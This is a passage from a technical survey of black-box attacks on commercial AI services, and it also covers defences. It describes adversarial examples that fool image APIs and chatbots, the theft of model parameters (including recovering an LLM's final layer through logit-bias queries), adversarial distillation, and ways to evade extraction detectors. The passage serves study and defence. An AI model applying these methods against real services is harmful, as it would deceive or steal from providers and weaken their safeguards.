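Here λ was 0.1. Each round doubled the collection, so six rounds turned the 100 drawn digits into 6,400 labelled inputs. Papernot and colleagues had first tried sending random noise, but the substitutes learned nothing useful from the replies, probably because noise looks nothing like a digit.

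The two-feature model shows why the direction of the step matters. The input (0.2, 0.8) has a sum of 0.1, so the service puts it in class 1. Using a substitute with the right signs, the attacker steps to (0.3, 0.7), where the sum is 0.4. The service returns class 1 again, so the attacker learns little. A step the other way leads to (0.1, 0.9), where the sum is −0.2. The service now returns class 0, so the attacker learns that the boundary lies between this point and the original input.

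Papernot and colleagues found that reversing the step every few rounds did improve the substitute. In a local test against a neural network, its agreement with the target rose from 78% to 89%. They suggested a different reason for the improvement, that repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of the valid range.

The substitutes classified digits poorly. The one built from test digits was 81% accurate, and the one built from drawn digits was 67% accurate. Even so, at ε = 0.3, MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with the first and 78.72% of those made with the second.

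The researchers then repeated the attack on digit classifiers they had trained through Amazon Machine Learning and Google's Prediction API. They started from 100 test digits and used either a neural network or a logistic model as the substitute. The table gives the share of 10,000 altered digits that each service misclassified, again at ε = 0.3.

| Queries | Amazon, neural substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, neural substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
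|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The refinements were the reversed steps and a cap on growth. After the third round, the attacker extends only 400 randomly chosen inputs per round. At Amazon's 2016 price, 800 queries cost 8 cents.

These were easy targets. An MNIST digit has 784 grey pixels and belongs to one of ten classes. A limit of 0.3 lets each pixel change by about 77 of 255 brightness steps, six times the limit of 0.05 common in tests on photographs. People can still read the digits, but the change is visible. Amazon's and Google's classifiers were only about 92% accurate without an attack, and the rates in the table include digits they would have misread anyway. According to Amazon's documentation, its model was a form of logistic regression,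 which explains why a logistic substitute did so well after 800 queries.

The researchers had created all three classifiers on their own accounts, so the attack harmed nobody, but they knew the training data. They had uploaded the digits to Amazon and Google as tables of numbers, so those services didn't have to decode or resize images. Although the trial was a fair test of an attacker who doesn't know the model, it only weakly tested whether the attack would work against a full serving pipeline.

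The attack can no longer be repeated on the original services, because Salesforce bought MetaMind in 2016 and closed its public service, Google shut down the Prediction API in 2018, and Amazon Machine Learning no longer accepts new users.

The attack also evaded some defences that depend on gradient masking. In a local test, Papernot and colleagues trained a digit network on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15 and attacked it with ε = 0.4. FGSM examples computed from the network's own file fooled it 43% of the time, while examples computed from a substitute fooled it 71% of the time, because the substitute had useful gradients where the target's were misleading. When they trained the network with ε = 0.3 and attacked at the same limit, the substitute's examples succeeded only 1.3% of the time.

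### A chosen label on Google Cloud Vision

Google Cloud Vision is a harder target than a digit classifier because Google trained it on its own data to label any photograph. In *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues attacked it by querying it, without a local model. They describe this as the first targeted attack on a commercially deployed machine-learning system.

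One team estimated gradients with natural evolution strategies and reported needing 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier methods, which measured one pixel at a time or relied on substitute models.

Google's service listed only its most likely labels, and the target label would not normally be among them for the original photograph. The researchers therefore started from a picture of the target class, whose label was already on the list. They made this picture more like the original for as long as the label stayed listed, then used estimated gradients to raise the label's score so that they could change the picture further. They repeated these steps until the picture looked like the original but Google still returned the target label.

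The later version, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), treats this as one of three situations that a customer may face. The other two are a tight query limit and replies that contain only labels. The paper measures its methods on a local ImageNet classifier and uses Google's service as a demonstration. The demonstration shows that adversarial images exist for a live product, but does not measure how often an attacker would find them.

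### Transfer to four image services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) measured how often transfer attacks succeeded against Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition and the image services of Alibaba and Baidu. They tested two tasks, naming objects and classifying people as male or female. For each task, they altered 200 photographs in 180 ways, using different combinations of substitute models, training methods and attack algorithms, which gave 36,000 images. Google did not offer gender classification, so that task had three targets.

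Even deciding whether an attack had worked was difficult. A laboratory classifier picks one class from a fixed list, but these services return several labels from their own vocabularies. Amazon labelled a picture of a baseball "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%), so a test using only the top label would have wrongly recorded an error. For a handwritten zero, Amazon returned "Text", "Number" and "Symbol", all correct, but never "zero", so the digit tests of 2016 would have made little sense on such a service.

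Mao and colleagues therefore read the services' replies to the unaltered photographs and listed by hand which labels counted as correct for each class. They ignored labels below 50% confidence for Amazon and Google and below 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, because those last two services give low scores to many correct labels. An attack caused a misclassification if no correct label remained above the threshold. It produced a match if the service returned the same wrong class as the substitute. The table gives averages over all settings that used a ResNet as the substitute.

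| Service | Misclassified | Matched the substitute's wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

Alibaba's second figure can exceed its first because one reply may contain both the correct label and the wrong one. The misclassification rates include photographs that a service mislabels even without an attack. Mao and colleagues advise against ranking the companies by these figures, which depend on ten object classes and a hand-made list of labels.

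The averages are for an attacker who picks a method at random, and a better choice helps somewhat. The study's regression implies that FGSM on a plain ResNet would cause a misclassification about 31% of the time on Google and 15% on Amazon. Both figures are far below the 79% to 98% that Papernot and colleagues achieved, but the two studies differ in more than the target. Mao and colleagues trained their substitutes on public photographs, without using any replies from the service being imitated.

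Several laboratory findings about transfer did not hold on these services. On the object task, substitutes with 18, 34 and 50 layers did equally well, although earlier work had recommended simple ones. On the gender task, the best depth depended on whether the attacker wanted to turn "female" into "male" or the reverse. No family of networks stood out, whereas another study had found that examples from the VGG family transferred to every target and those from other families rarely did. Attackers had also learned to raise the substitute's raw score for the wrong class far above its other scores, but a larger gap often did not help here.

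Mao and colleagues blame the conditions of the earlier tests. In many of them, the attacker had the target's training data, the target was about as complex as the substitute model, or the images were tiny ones that commercial services were not built to process.

One laboratory finding did hold on the live services. FGSM caused about 7 percentage points more misclassifications than PGD, even though PGD is the stronger attack for someone who has the model file. A likely reason is that PGD adapts its changes to details that only the substitute model has. FGSM also changes every pixel by the full ε, which makes the total change larger, and Mao and colleagues found that the total size of a change predicted transfer much better than the largest change to any pixel.

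### Twenty queries and a label

In 2026, Liu and colleagues tried their label-only attack on Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga. They compute a starting pattern from the photograph's mix of coarse and fine detail, which takes no queries, whereas HopSkipJump starts from random noise. The pattern raises some colour values and lowers others by the same amount. The attacker then flips runs of neighbouring values at once and keeps a flip if a smaller change now alters the label.

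Because of the price of commercial queries, Liu and colleagues compared their method only with ADBA, the best earlier attack in their local tests. The table shows the results for ε = 0.05. The averages include only successful attacks.

| Service | ADBA: success | ADBA: average queries | New method: success | New method: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% | 28 | 100% | 19 |
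| Imagga | 83% | 105 | 100% | 20 |
| Baidu | 65% | 26 | 90% | 20 |
| Tencent | 33% | 26 | 75% | 20 |

With ε = 0.1, the new method succeeded on 97% to 100% of the photographs after about 16 queries each. At $1 per 1,000 requests, the queries cost less than two cents per photograph.

These figures seem to contradict Wu and colleagues' finding that attacks tend to do worse through a server. They are even better than Liu and colleagues' results on a local ResNet-50, where the same method fooled the model on 55% of images within 50 queries and needed a limit of 3,000 to reach 100%. Commercial models may be more fragile than a standard research network, but the gap could also come from how success is counted. Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the top label differs from the correct one. On a service that labels the same picture both "Sports" and "Baseball", the top label can change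 and still be right. Mao and colleagues' hand-made lists set a stricter test, so the 100% on Google and the 23% in the earlier study measure different things.

An attack of twenty queries also leaves a provider little time to react. In a local test against the Blacklight detector, Liu and colleagues allowed their attack 100 queries per image. Blacklight caught the plain version on 76.5% of the images. When they added random noise to each query, Blacklight caught none, and the attack still fooled the model on 43% of the images.

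### Making chatbots describe the wrong picture

General-purpose chatbots that accept images don't choose from a list of classes, so an attacker tries to change how they describe a picture. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, altered photographs to make GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe a different scene. In one example, all three described a panda as a dog.

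The attacker can run the first stage on either the target or a local stand-in, so the study compares the two routes directly. The attacker covers one small region of the photograph at a time with a grey patch and asks a model three kinds of question about it. The answers show which regions the model relies on and where it is easiest to mislead. Three questions for each of 40 patches, plus one about the uncovered photograph, make 121 queries.

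In the second stage, the attacker computes gradients on eight open image models and concentrates the changes in the regions from the first stage. The attacker neither obtains nor estimates gradients from the target. In the version that probes the target, the target answers the 121 questions. In the proxy version, the open model Qwen3-VL answers them on the attacker's machine, and the target receives only the finished image.

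The researchers tested 100 pairs of pictures with ε = 16/255, or about 0.06. Of the three earlier attacks in the table, FOA-Attack and M-Attack use only local models, while the version of AttackVLM shown estimates gradients by querying the target.

| Attack | Queries to the target per image | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing the target | 121 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
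| Probing a local proxy | 0 | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| FOA-Attack | 0 | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| M-Attack | 0 | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| AttackVLM with queries | About 800 | 3% | 2% | 0% |

Querying the target cost about 15 cents per image for GPT-5 and 21 cents for each of the other two. The proxy version had no fees but took more than six minutes of computation per image. Querying the target raised the success rate by only 4 to 6 percentage points over the proxy version, and with 100 images a difference of that size could be due to chance. For Claude, the 95% confidence intervals are 60% to 78% with the target's answers and 54% to 73% with the proxy's.

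Knowing where to put the changes mattered a great deal for Claude and little for the others. Leaving out the first stage cut the success rate from 70% to 19% on Claude, but only from 97% to 91% on GPT-5. An attacker with a good local proxy could get most of this benefit without the provider seeing any trials. The AttackVLM row shows that queries alone don't guarantee success, since using 800 of them to estimate gradients achieved almost nothing.

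The headline rates depend on a lenient definition of success. A language model compared the target's description of the altered image with its description of the intended scene and scored their similarity from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.3 counted as a success. At a threshold of 0.5, the rates for the version that probes the target fall to 69%, 59% and 31%. At 0.8, they fall to 28%, 29% and 7%.

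Three people judged 300 of the replies from the proxy version without seeing the scores, and they agreed with the 0.3 threshold in 93.7% of cases, so the models usually described something like the intended scene. However, they seldom described all of it. In the version that probes the target, GPT-5 mentioned at least one of three keywords for the intended scene 91% of the time, but all three only 22% of the time.

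The size of the change matters just as much. With ε halved to 8/255, the version that probes the target succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-5, 46% on Gemini and 5% on Claude. At 4/255, the rates were 26%, 11% and 1%. Claude's 70% therefore applies only to ε = 16/255, and a tester who had stopped at 8/255 would have called the model robust.

### Testing someone else's system

Researchers who attack a live service are subject to the provider's rules. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may have broken the services' terms of use, which often forbid automated probing. They used registered accounts, paid the fees, kept the number of queries low, and say they are notifying the companies. They thought the usual process for reporting security bugs was a poor fit, because the weakness is common to neural networks and has no single fault to repair. Papernot and colleagues avoided much of the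 problem by attacking only models they had trained themselves, and they notified all three companies.

Query attacks also make large samples impractical. Mao and colleagues could test 36,000 altered images per task because a transfer attack takes one request per image for each service. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy needed 12,100 queries per chatbot to test only 100 pairs of pictures. A sample of 100 pairs is large enough to distinguish rates of 70% and 20%, but not 97% and 93%.

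A successful attack on a live service shows that the altered input got through the whole pipeline. A failure is harder to interpret, because the tester can't see whether the model was robust to the change or the pipeline erased it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested the effect of processing by applying it themselves to 50 altered images before sending them to GPT-5. Without processing, 94% of the attacks succeeded. The rate stayed between 90% and 96% after JPEG compression, but fell to 56% after smoothing, which averages neighbouring pixels. A provider could therefore stop many of these attacks by smoothing uploads, though the experiment doesn't show what OpenAI's own pipeline does.

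Testers may not know which version of a model they have reached. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy uploaded 100 altered images from the proxy version by hand to the chatbots' ordinary websites. They report that 92% succeeded, compared with an average of 79% in their main test. They may have picked images that work unusually well, or the websites may have run different models. The caption under one of their example replies lists the model as GPT-5.5, not GPT-5.

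## Copying a model through its predictions

A customer who builds a good copy of a remote model has a local model file and can work on it without the provider watching. The copy also keeps working after the provider closes the customer's account or replaces the original model. How useful the copy is depends on how closely it has to match the original.

### What counts as a copy

In 2020 Matthew Jagielski and colleagues sorted extraction attacks by what the attacker wants to reproduce. The copy might need to do the task about as well as the original (task accuracy), or to give the same answers, including the wrong ones (fidelity). The strictest goal is a copy that gives the same output as the original on every possible input. Even then the attacker can't always recover the original parameters, because different sets of parameters can compute the same function, as with the rescaled neuron in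 the kink attack.

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test pictures correctly. One copy gets 85 of those 90 right, plus 7 of the 10 that the original got wrong. It is 92% accurate, better than the original, but gives the same label as the original on at most 88 pictures. A second copy gets 88 of the 90 right and repeats all ten of the original's mistakes. It is 88% accurate but gives the same label as the original on 98 pictures.

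Someone who wants to stop paying for queries would prefer a copy that gives correct answers. A spammer who wants to get past a filter needs a copy that reproduces the filter's mistakes, because those mistakes let spam through. The attacker's goal also determines how to measure agreement between the copy and the original. Tramèr and colleagues measured it both on inputs that resemble the training data and on inputs drawn evenly from the whole range of possible values. A copy can match the original well on the first set and badly on the second, because most of that range consists of strange inputs that customers rarely send.

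In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) tested what makes a copy of a neural network accurate and what helps adversarial examples crafted on the copy transfer to the target. Labels alone were enough for an accurate copy, but probabilities improved transfer. Using the target's own architecture also improved transfer, though a more complex architecture could give a more accurate copy. The researchers chose the learning rate and length of training by testing candidates on the data they had already collected, instead of using fixed rules. With this tuning and new ways of generating queries, their copies were up to 46 percentage points more accurate than those from earlier attacks.

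### Exact copies from BigML and Amazon

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues tried to extract four models that they had trained in their own accounts on two commercial services. Each copy matched the original on every input they tested.

| Service | Model | Data set | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adult (census records) | 1,485 | 2.5 minutes |
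| BigML | Decision tree | German Credit | 1,150 | 10.5 minutes |
| BigML | Decision tree | Steak Survey | 4,013 | 35 minutes |

Most of the time went on waiting for replies. At Amazon's 2016 price, the two logistic models cost 7 and 15 cents to copy.

In the Amazon attack, the attacker solved equations for the weights, as in the two-feature example. Copying BigML's decision trees required another method. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input and ends at a leaf, which holds the answer. The confidence score depends on how many training examples at that leaf had the right label. Two leaves rarely have exactly the same score, so the attacker can use it to identify the leaf.

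Take a small tree that judges loan applications:

- Income of 30,000 or less: refuse, with a score of 13/16, or 0.8125.
- Income above 30,000, age 40 or less: approve, with a score of 16/18, or 0.8889.
- Income above 30,000, age above 40: approve, with a score of 18/19, or 0.9474.

The attacker sends an applicant aged 50 with an income of 50,000 and receives "approve, 0.9474". They then lower the age, keeping the income fixed, until the score changes to 0.8889, and use binary search to place the change at age 40. The same search on income finds the tree's other split. An attacker who received only labels would get "approve" at every age and never learn that the tree uses age. BigML also accepted queries with some features left blank, which can make this search much faster.

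Label-only methods, which don't use confidence scores, still copied several kinds of model closely, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries as methods that use the scores. The largest increases were for neural networks and multiclass models. With 100 times as many queries, the 650-query attack would still cost only $6.50 and take less than two hours.

Some of the copies also revealed information about the training data. The attack on Amazon leaked summary statistics of the training set. In kernel logistic regression, which classifies an input by its similarity to stored examples, the parameters include some of the training records, so extracting the model exposes those records.

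### The last layer of a language model

The methods that recover exact parameters from small networks do not work on large language models, for reasons given in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). These models accept tokens instead of continuous numbers, so an attacker cannot change an input by a tiny amount. They also contain components such as attention that the attacks can't handle, seldom use ReLU, return scores of limited precision, and are orders of magnitude larger than any network extracted so far.

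The researchers therefore worked backwards from the output. To choose the next token, a language model first computes a hidden vector, a list of h numbers that summarises the text so far. It then multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

raw scores = W · hidden vector

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers. Each reply contains 32,000 scores, but the model computes them from only those 4,096 numbers.

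A model with four tokens and a hidden width of 2 illustrates what this reveals. The last three columns are the raw scores for three prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Hidden vector (1, 2) | Hidden vector (3, 1) | Hidden vector (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The attacker sees only the scores but can still notice that the third column is exactly twice the first plus the second. Any further prompt adds a column that is also a mixture of the first two, because every hidden vector is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The rank of the matrix of replies is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a mixture of the others. Here it is 2, which is the hidden width.

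Real scores contain small rounding errors, so no column is a perfect mixture. The attacker instead computes singular values, which measure how far the replies spread in each independent direction, and looks for the point where they drop sharply. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden width of 2,048, the drop appeared once the attacker had collected slightly more than 2,048 replies. For five of the six open models tested, the method's estimate was within 1 of the nominal width. For the sixth, the smallest version of GPT-2, it reported 757 instead of the nominal 768, and the researchers found that this model uses only 757 dimensions.

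The replies also contain most of what the attacker needs to reconstruct W. In the example, the first two columns of scores are W multiplied by an unknown 2 by 2 matrix made of the two hidden vectors. No set of replies can completely reveal this matrix, because a model with a transformed W would give the same replies if its hidden vectors had the inverse transformation applied.

No commercial service returned all the raw scores. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's API gave customers log probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let them make chosen tokens more or less likely by adding a bias to their scores. The attacker could combine these two features to recover the missing scores. For the first prompt in the table, token C has the highest score and D the lowest. Adding a bias of 10 to D raises its log probability to about −0.001 and lowers C's to about −7.001. D now leads by 7, so its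 raw score is 3 below C's. Each query revealed the scores of four tokens relative to a reference token, which took the fifth place on the list.

OpenAI permitted tests on five of its models and confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers agreed not to publish the widths of the two newer models and extracted the whole layer only from ada and babbage.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the layer |
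|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Matthew Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness at about the same time. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested removing the bias feature, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refusing requests that combine a bias with log probabilities. The last change would make the attack about ten times as expensive but would not stop it, because an attacker who sees only the chosen token can keep adjusting the biases until the model chooses a different one. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per score,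 compared with a quarter of a query when log probabilities were available.

The stolen layer has little practical use by itself. In LLaMA 7B, the equivalent layer has 131 million parameters, about 2% of the total. A competitor could use the hidden width as a hint about a model's overall size. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers underneath, and did not settle whether such attacks threaten developers more than distillation already does.

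### What passes from teacher to student

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026), a brief from an association of AI companies, distinguishes this practice from distillation by malicious actors, who may copy a model's abilities without its safety measures. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported campaigns of this malicious kind by Chinese companies, as Toner (2026) told the US Senate.

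The attacker sends the teacher many questions and saves the replies, then adjusts the student's parameters until it gives high probability to the words in those replies. This process does not directly move the student's parameters towards the teacher's. The two models may have different architectures and sizes, and many sets of parameters would produce the same text.

The student also learns only from the questions the attacker asked. If the collection contains no refusals, the student can't learn from it when to refuse. Skills can still extend beyond those questions. OpenAI warns in *Combatting adversarial distillation* that a student trained on harmless coding and defensive security work may learn skills that apply to attacks.

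Recent language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but the providers of the strongest closed models show customers only a summary of it. Someone copying a model through its replies therefore often lacks the most valuable training material. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) tested how much a student model can learn from a teacher without the reasoning. They trained the student on the teacher's actions and left the space for reasoning empty. To keep the student close to its original behaviour, they penalised changes in how it handled text it had generated itself. When allowed to reason before acting, the trained student still did so in its own style, while acting like the teacher.

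The table gives success rates on AppWorld, a test in which a model completes everyday tasks by operating simulated apps. The number in each student's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Student | What it learned from | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Actions of the open model Qwen3.6-27B | 7% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | The same actions | 12% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | The same actions, with short summaries of the reasoning | 7% | 35% |
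| Qwen3-4B | Visible outputs and reasoning summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | 7% | 48% |

Training on Luna's outputs also raised the small student's score from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. In the Qwen experiment, adding summaries more than doubled the improvement, so a provider that replaces its model's reasoning with summaries still gives away much of the reasoning's value. These figures measure the student's improvement, not the fraction of Luna's ability it acquired.

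Student models seem to learn more from full reasoning traces than from shortened ones. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) collected about 283,000 correct reasoning traces from each of two open teacher models and had other models compress them to between 9% and 21% of their original length. Student models trained on the compressed traces learned two to eight times as fast and wrote shorter answers, but the full traces gave the highest accuracy at every student size.

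OpenAI published a similar comparison for cybersecurity in November 2026. It trained copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive security. One copy learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that a customer can normally see. After the first round of training, the student trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on security tests. OpenAI then trained both further with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

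After this second round, which student did better depended on how much computing the students could use to answer. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student with the exact reasoning led only at the highest level tested, and the other student led at lower levels. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* more loosely describes the remaining lead as being at "higher inference budgets".

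OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning can limit the spread of offensive skills. The result supports this for an attacker who does no further training, or who can run the student for a long time on each task. An attacker who trains the student further and runs it only briefly on each task would have done better in this test with the visible output alone. OpenAI also ran the study itself and has a commercial interest in protecting the reasoning.

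Attackers can also get around the summaries by having a second model write plausible reasoning to fit the visible answers, or they can try to recover the hidden reasoning itself, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports.

### Making the replies less useful

A provider can round its scores so that each reply contains less information. In the loan example, rounding to one decimal turns both 0.8889 and 0.9474 into 0.9, so the attacker can no longer tell the two "approve" leaves apart and may miss the question about age. This hardly hinders the attacker here, because the copy still makes the same decisions. In a larger tree, the attacker might mistake an unexplored leaf for one they had already seen and miss a whole branch. For linear models, rounding mostly forces the attacker to send more queries.

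Random noise can hide the rank of a language model's replies, because the third column in the small example would no longer be an exact mixture of the first two. Carlini and colleagues expect that enough noise would stop their attack, but it could also make the scores less useful to honest customers. They also misled the attack without materially changing the model's predictions, by adding artificial dimensions to the last layer of a version of GPT-2 so that its hidden width of 768 looked like 1,024.

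Withholding scores altogether is a stronger measure, but its effect depends on the attacker's goal. It greatly increases the number of queries needed for exact extraction, while experiments by Juuti and colleagues suggest that it barely hinders someone who only wants an accurate copy. It does nothing against ordinary distillation of a language model, because the student model is trained on the text the customer has paid for.

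The provider can instead alter the text so that a student model learns less from it. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), the teacher sometimes picks words that would make a student trained on them perform worse. In tests on mathematics problems, students learned significantly less from these texts than from ordinary ones that were just as accurate. In a talk on the paper, Zico Kolter gave an example in which the teacher solved 80% of the problems and the student's accuracy fell from 62% to about 45%.

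Most of the altered text looked reasonable, but a problem about schoolchildren's money might contain a stray piece of computer code. Honest customers would also see these oddities. Kolter acknowledged that an attacker could probably get around the method, for instance by removing the strange passages before training.

### Watermarks

A watermark may help a provider prove afterwards that its model was copied, though it does not prevent copying. The provider of a classifier can choose a few secret inputs and answer them wrongly on purpose. If a competitor's model makes the same mistakes, it probably learned from the provider's replies. This works best against high-fidelity copies. A copy made only for accuracy may not repeat the mistakes, and the provider can't use an input as a test if the attacker never sent it.

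For text, the provider can secretly divide the vocabulary in half and make its model slightly prefer words from one half. Suppose ordinary text draws 50% of its words from the preferred half and a suspect model draws 52%. In 10,000 words, the suspect model would use 5,200 preferred words instead of the expected 5,000. If each word were an independent draw, the count would usually vary by about 50, so a difference of 200, four times that, would be very unlikely by chance.

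An attacker can weaken the signal by having another model paraphrase the replies or by mixing them with text from elsewhere. If the student did not pick up the preference during training, the test detects nothing. A positive result shows only that the model learned from watermarked text, which could have come from web pages published by other customers.

### Detecting extraction in traffic

Stateful detectors for adversarial examples look for nearly identical uploads. Extraction queries may all be different, so a detector has to examine them together. Juuti and colleagues built one of the first general detectors, called PRADA. It tracks the distribution of a customer's successive queries, which is close to a bell curve in ordinary use, and raises an alarm when the distribution departs from that shape. In their tests, it caught every previously published extraction attack without a false alarm.

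Those attacks relied on artificial inputs, such as digits altered step by step. An attacker who wants to copy a language model can send ordinary sentences, none of which looks suspicious. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, therefore compare batches of 1,500 queries with a service's past traffic. A small language model turns each query into a vector, so that queries with similar meanings have similar vectors. The detector then calculates a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, which in its squared form is

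average similarity within past traffic + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

To compare a new batch of queries with past traffic, the provider adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If both groups come from the same kind of customer, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. Suppose the averages are 0.60 within past traffic, 0.70 within the new batch and 0.55 between them. The new queries then resemble one another more than they resemble normal traffic, and the result is 0.60 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.20. The provider sets the alarm level by comparing normal batches with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks.

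Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairings of attack and normal queries. They also adapted PRADA and other older methods to the same task. One of these methods uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far queries lie from the centre of normal traffic. The table gives the share of batches that set off an alarm.

| Attack queries in the batch | New detector | Mahalanobis distance | PRADA, adapted |
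|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.0% | 66.3% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

PRADA's poor result is consistent with the 2018 claim, because the attacks, the type of data and the version of the detector were all different. It shows that perfect detection of one generation of attacks is weak evidence that a detector will catch the next.

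Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms on a busy service. A provider that receives ten million requests a day would fill about 6,700 batches. With a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, the new detector would raise about 20 false alarms a day, while the adapted PRADA would raise almost 490. If seven batches a day consisted entirely of extraction queries, only about a quarter of the new detector's alarms would be genuine. The false-alarm rate may also be higher in practice than in the test, where the normal queries came from the same data sets as the past traffic. A real service's traffic can change when it gains a new group of customers or releases a new product.

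Attackers can respond by hiding their queries among harmless ones. If a single account sends 19 harmless queries for every useful one, the detector misses about two batches in five (the 5% row), but the attacker pays for 20 times as many queries. Spreading the attack over many accounts avoids this expense because other customers supply the harmless queries. The provider may still notice a change in the combined traffic, but it then has to work out which accounts are responsible.

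Attacks that used fixed templates or specialised medical questions were easier to detect than those that used Wikipedia text, which was closer in meaning to normal requests. Small models are also hard to protect with batch-level detection, because the 650 queries that copied one of Amazon's models would fill less than half a batch.

### Raising the price of a copy

Providers now combine several of these defences. According to unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾* (2026), Anthropic said in October 2026 that preliminary evidence showed its new measures had cut the data unauthorised distillers got from its Claude models by about 90% to 99%. The same article quotes a researcher at a large Chinese technology company, who told the news site 36Kr that useful data that once took one attempt may now take ten. This matches the lower end of Anthropic's estimate, but neither figure comes from an independent measurement.

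RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives for distillation, even if they make it much more expensive or the resulting models much worse. For example, a tenfold increase in cost may not deter a competitor. The report argues that governments may need broader policies.

Some developers have their own reasons to avoid distillation. Zhu Wenjia, who works on the later stages of training at the Chinese company ByteDance, explained in December 2026 why the company avoids it, according to IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026). Zhu called distillation the easiest way to release a strong model within a few months, but said that a few trillion tokens of good distilled data improve a model so quickly that its developers can no longer tell whether their earlier training was any good. Zhu also expects distillation to become less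 valuable as models' reasoning becomes harder to read.

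## Weaknesses that exist only in the served system

A perfect copy of a remote model would contain only its parameters, not the provider's cache, user accounts or the code that carries a conversation from one request to the next. A fault in any of these can harm customers even when the model itself is sound, and someone who tests only the model file cannot find it. The file may also differ from the model that customers reach.

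### Whether the endpoint runs the expected model

Companies that sell access to an open model such as Meta's Llama start from a file anyone can download, but they often change it. Many quantize it, which means storing each parameter with fewer digits to save memory and computing time. They may also fine-tune the model, add a watermark or make a mistake in the code that picks each word. Customers see only the replies, which are partly random, so one odd reply isn't enough to show that the served system differs from the original model.

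Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a problem of comparing two samples. The customer sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a reference, usually the published model on a machine they control, and collects several replies to each prompt from both. The test then works as follows:

1. Compare two replies to the same prompt character by character, and note the share of positions at which they agree.
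2. Use these shares as the similarities in the maximum mean discrepancy, the same quantity that the extraction detector calculated for batches of queries.
3. Pool all the replies, split them at random into two groups and repeat the calculation many times, to see how large a value chance alone produces.

Suppose the reference replies agree with each other at 20% of positions, the endpoint's replies agree with each other at 30%, and a reference reply and an endpoint reply agree at 21%. The discrepancy is 0.20 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.21 = 0.08. If only three of 1,000 random splits give a larger value, the endpoint is very probably running something different from the reference.

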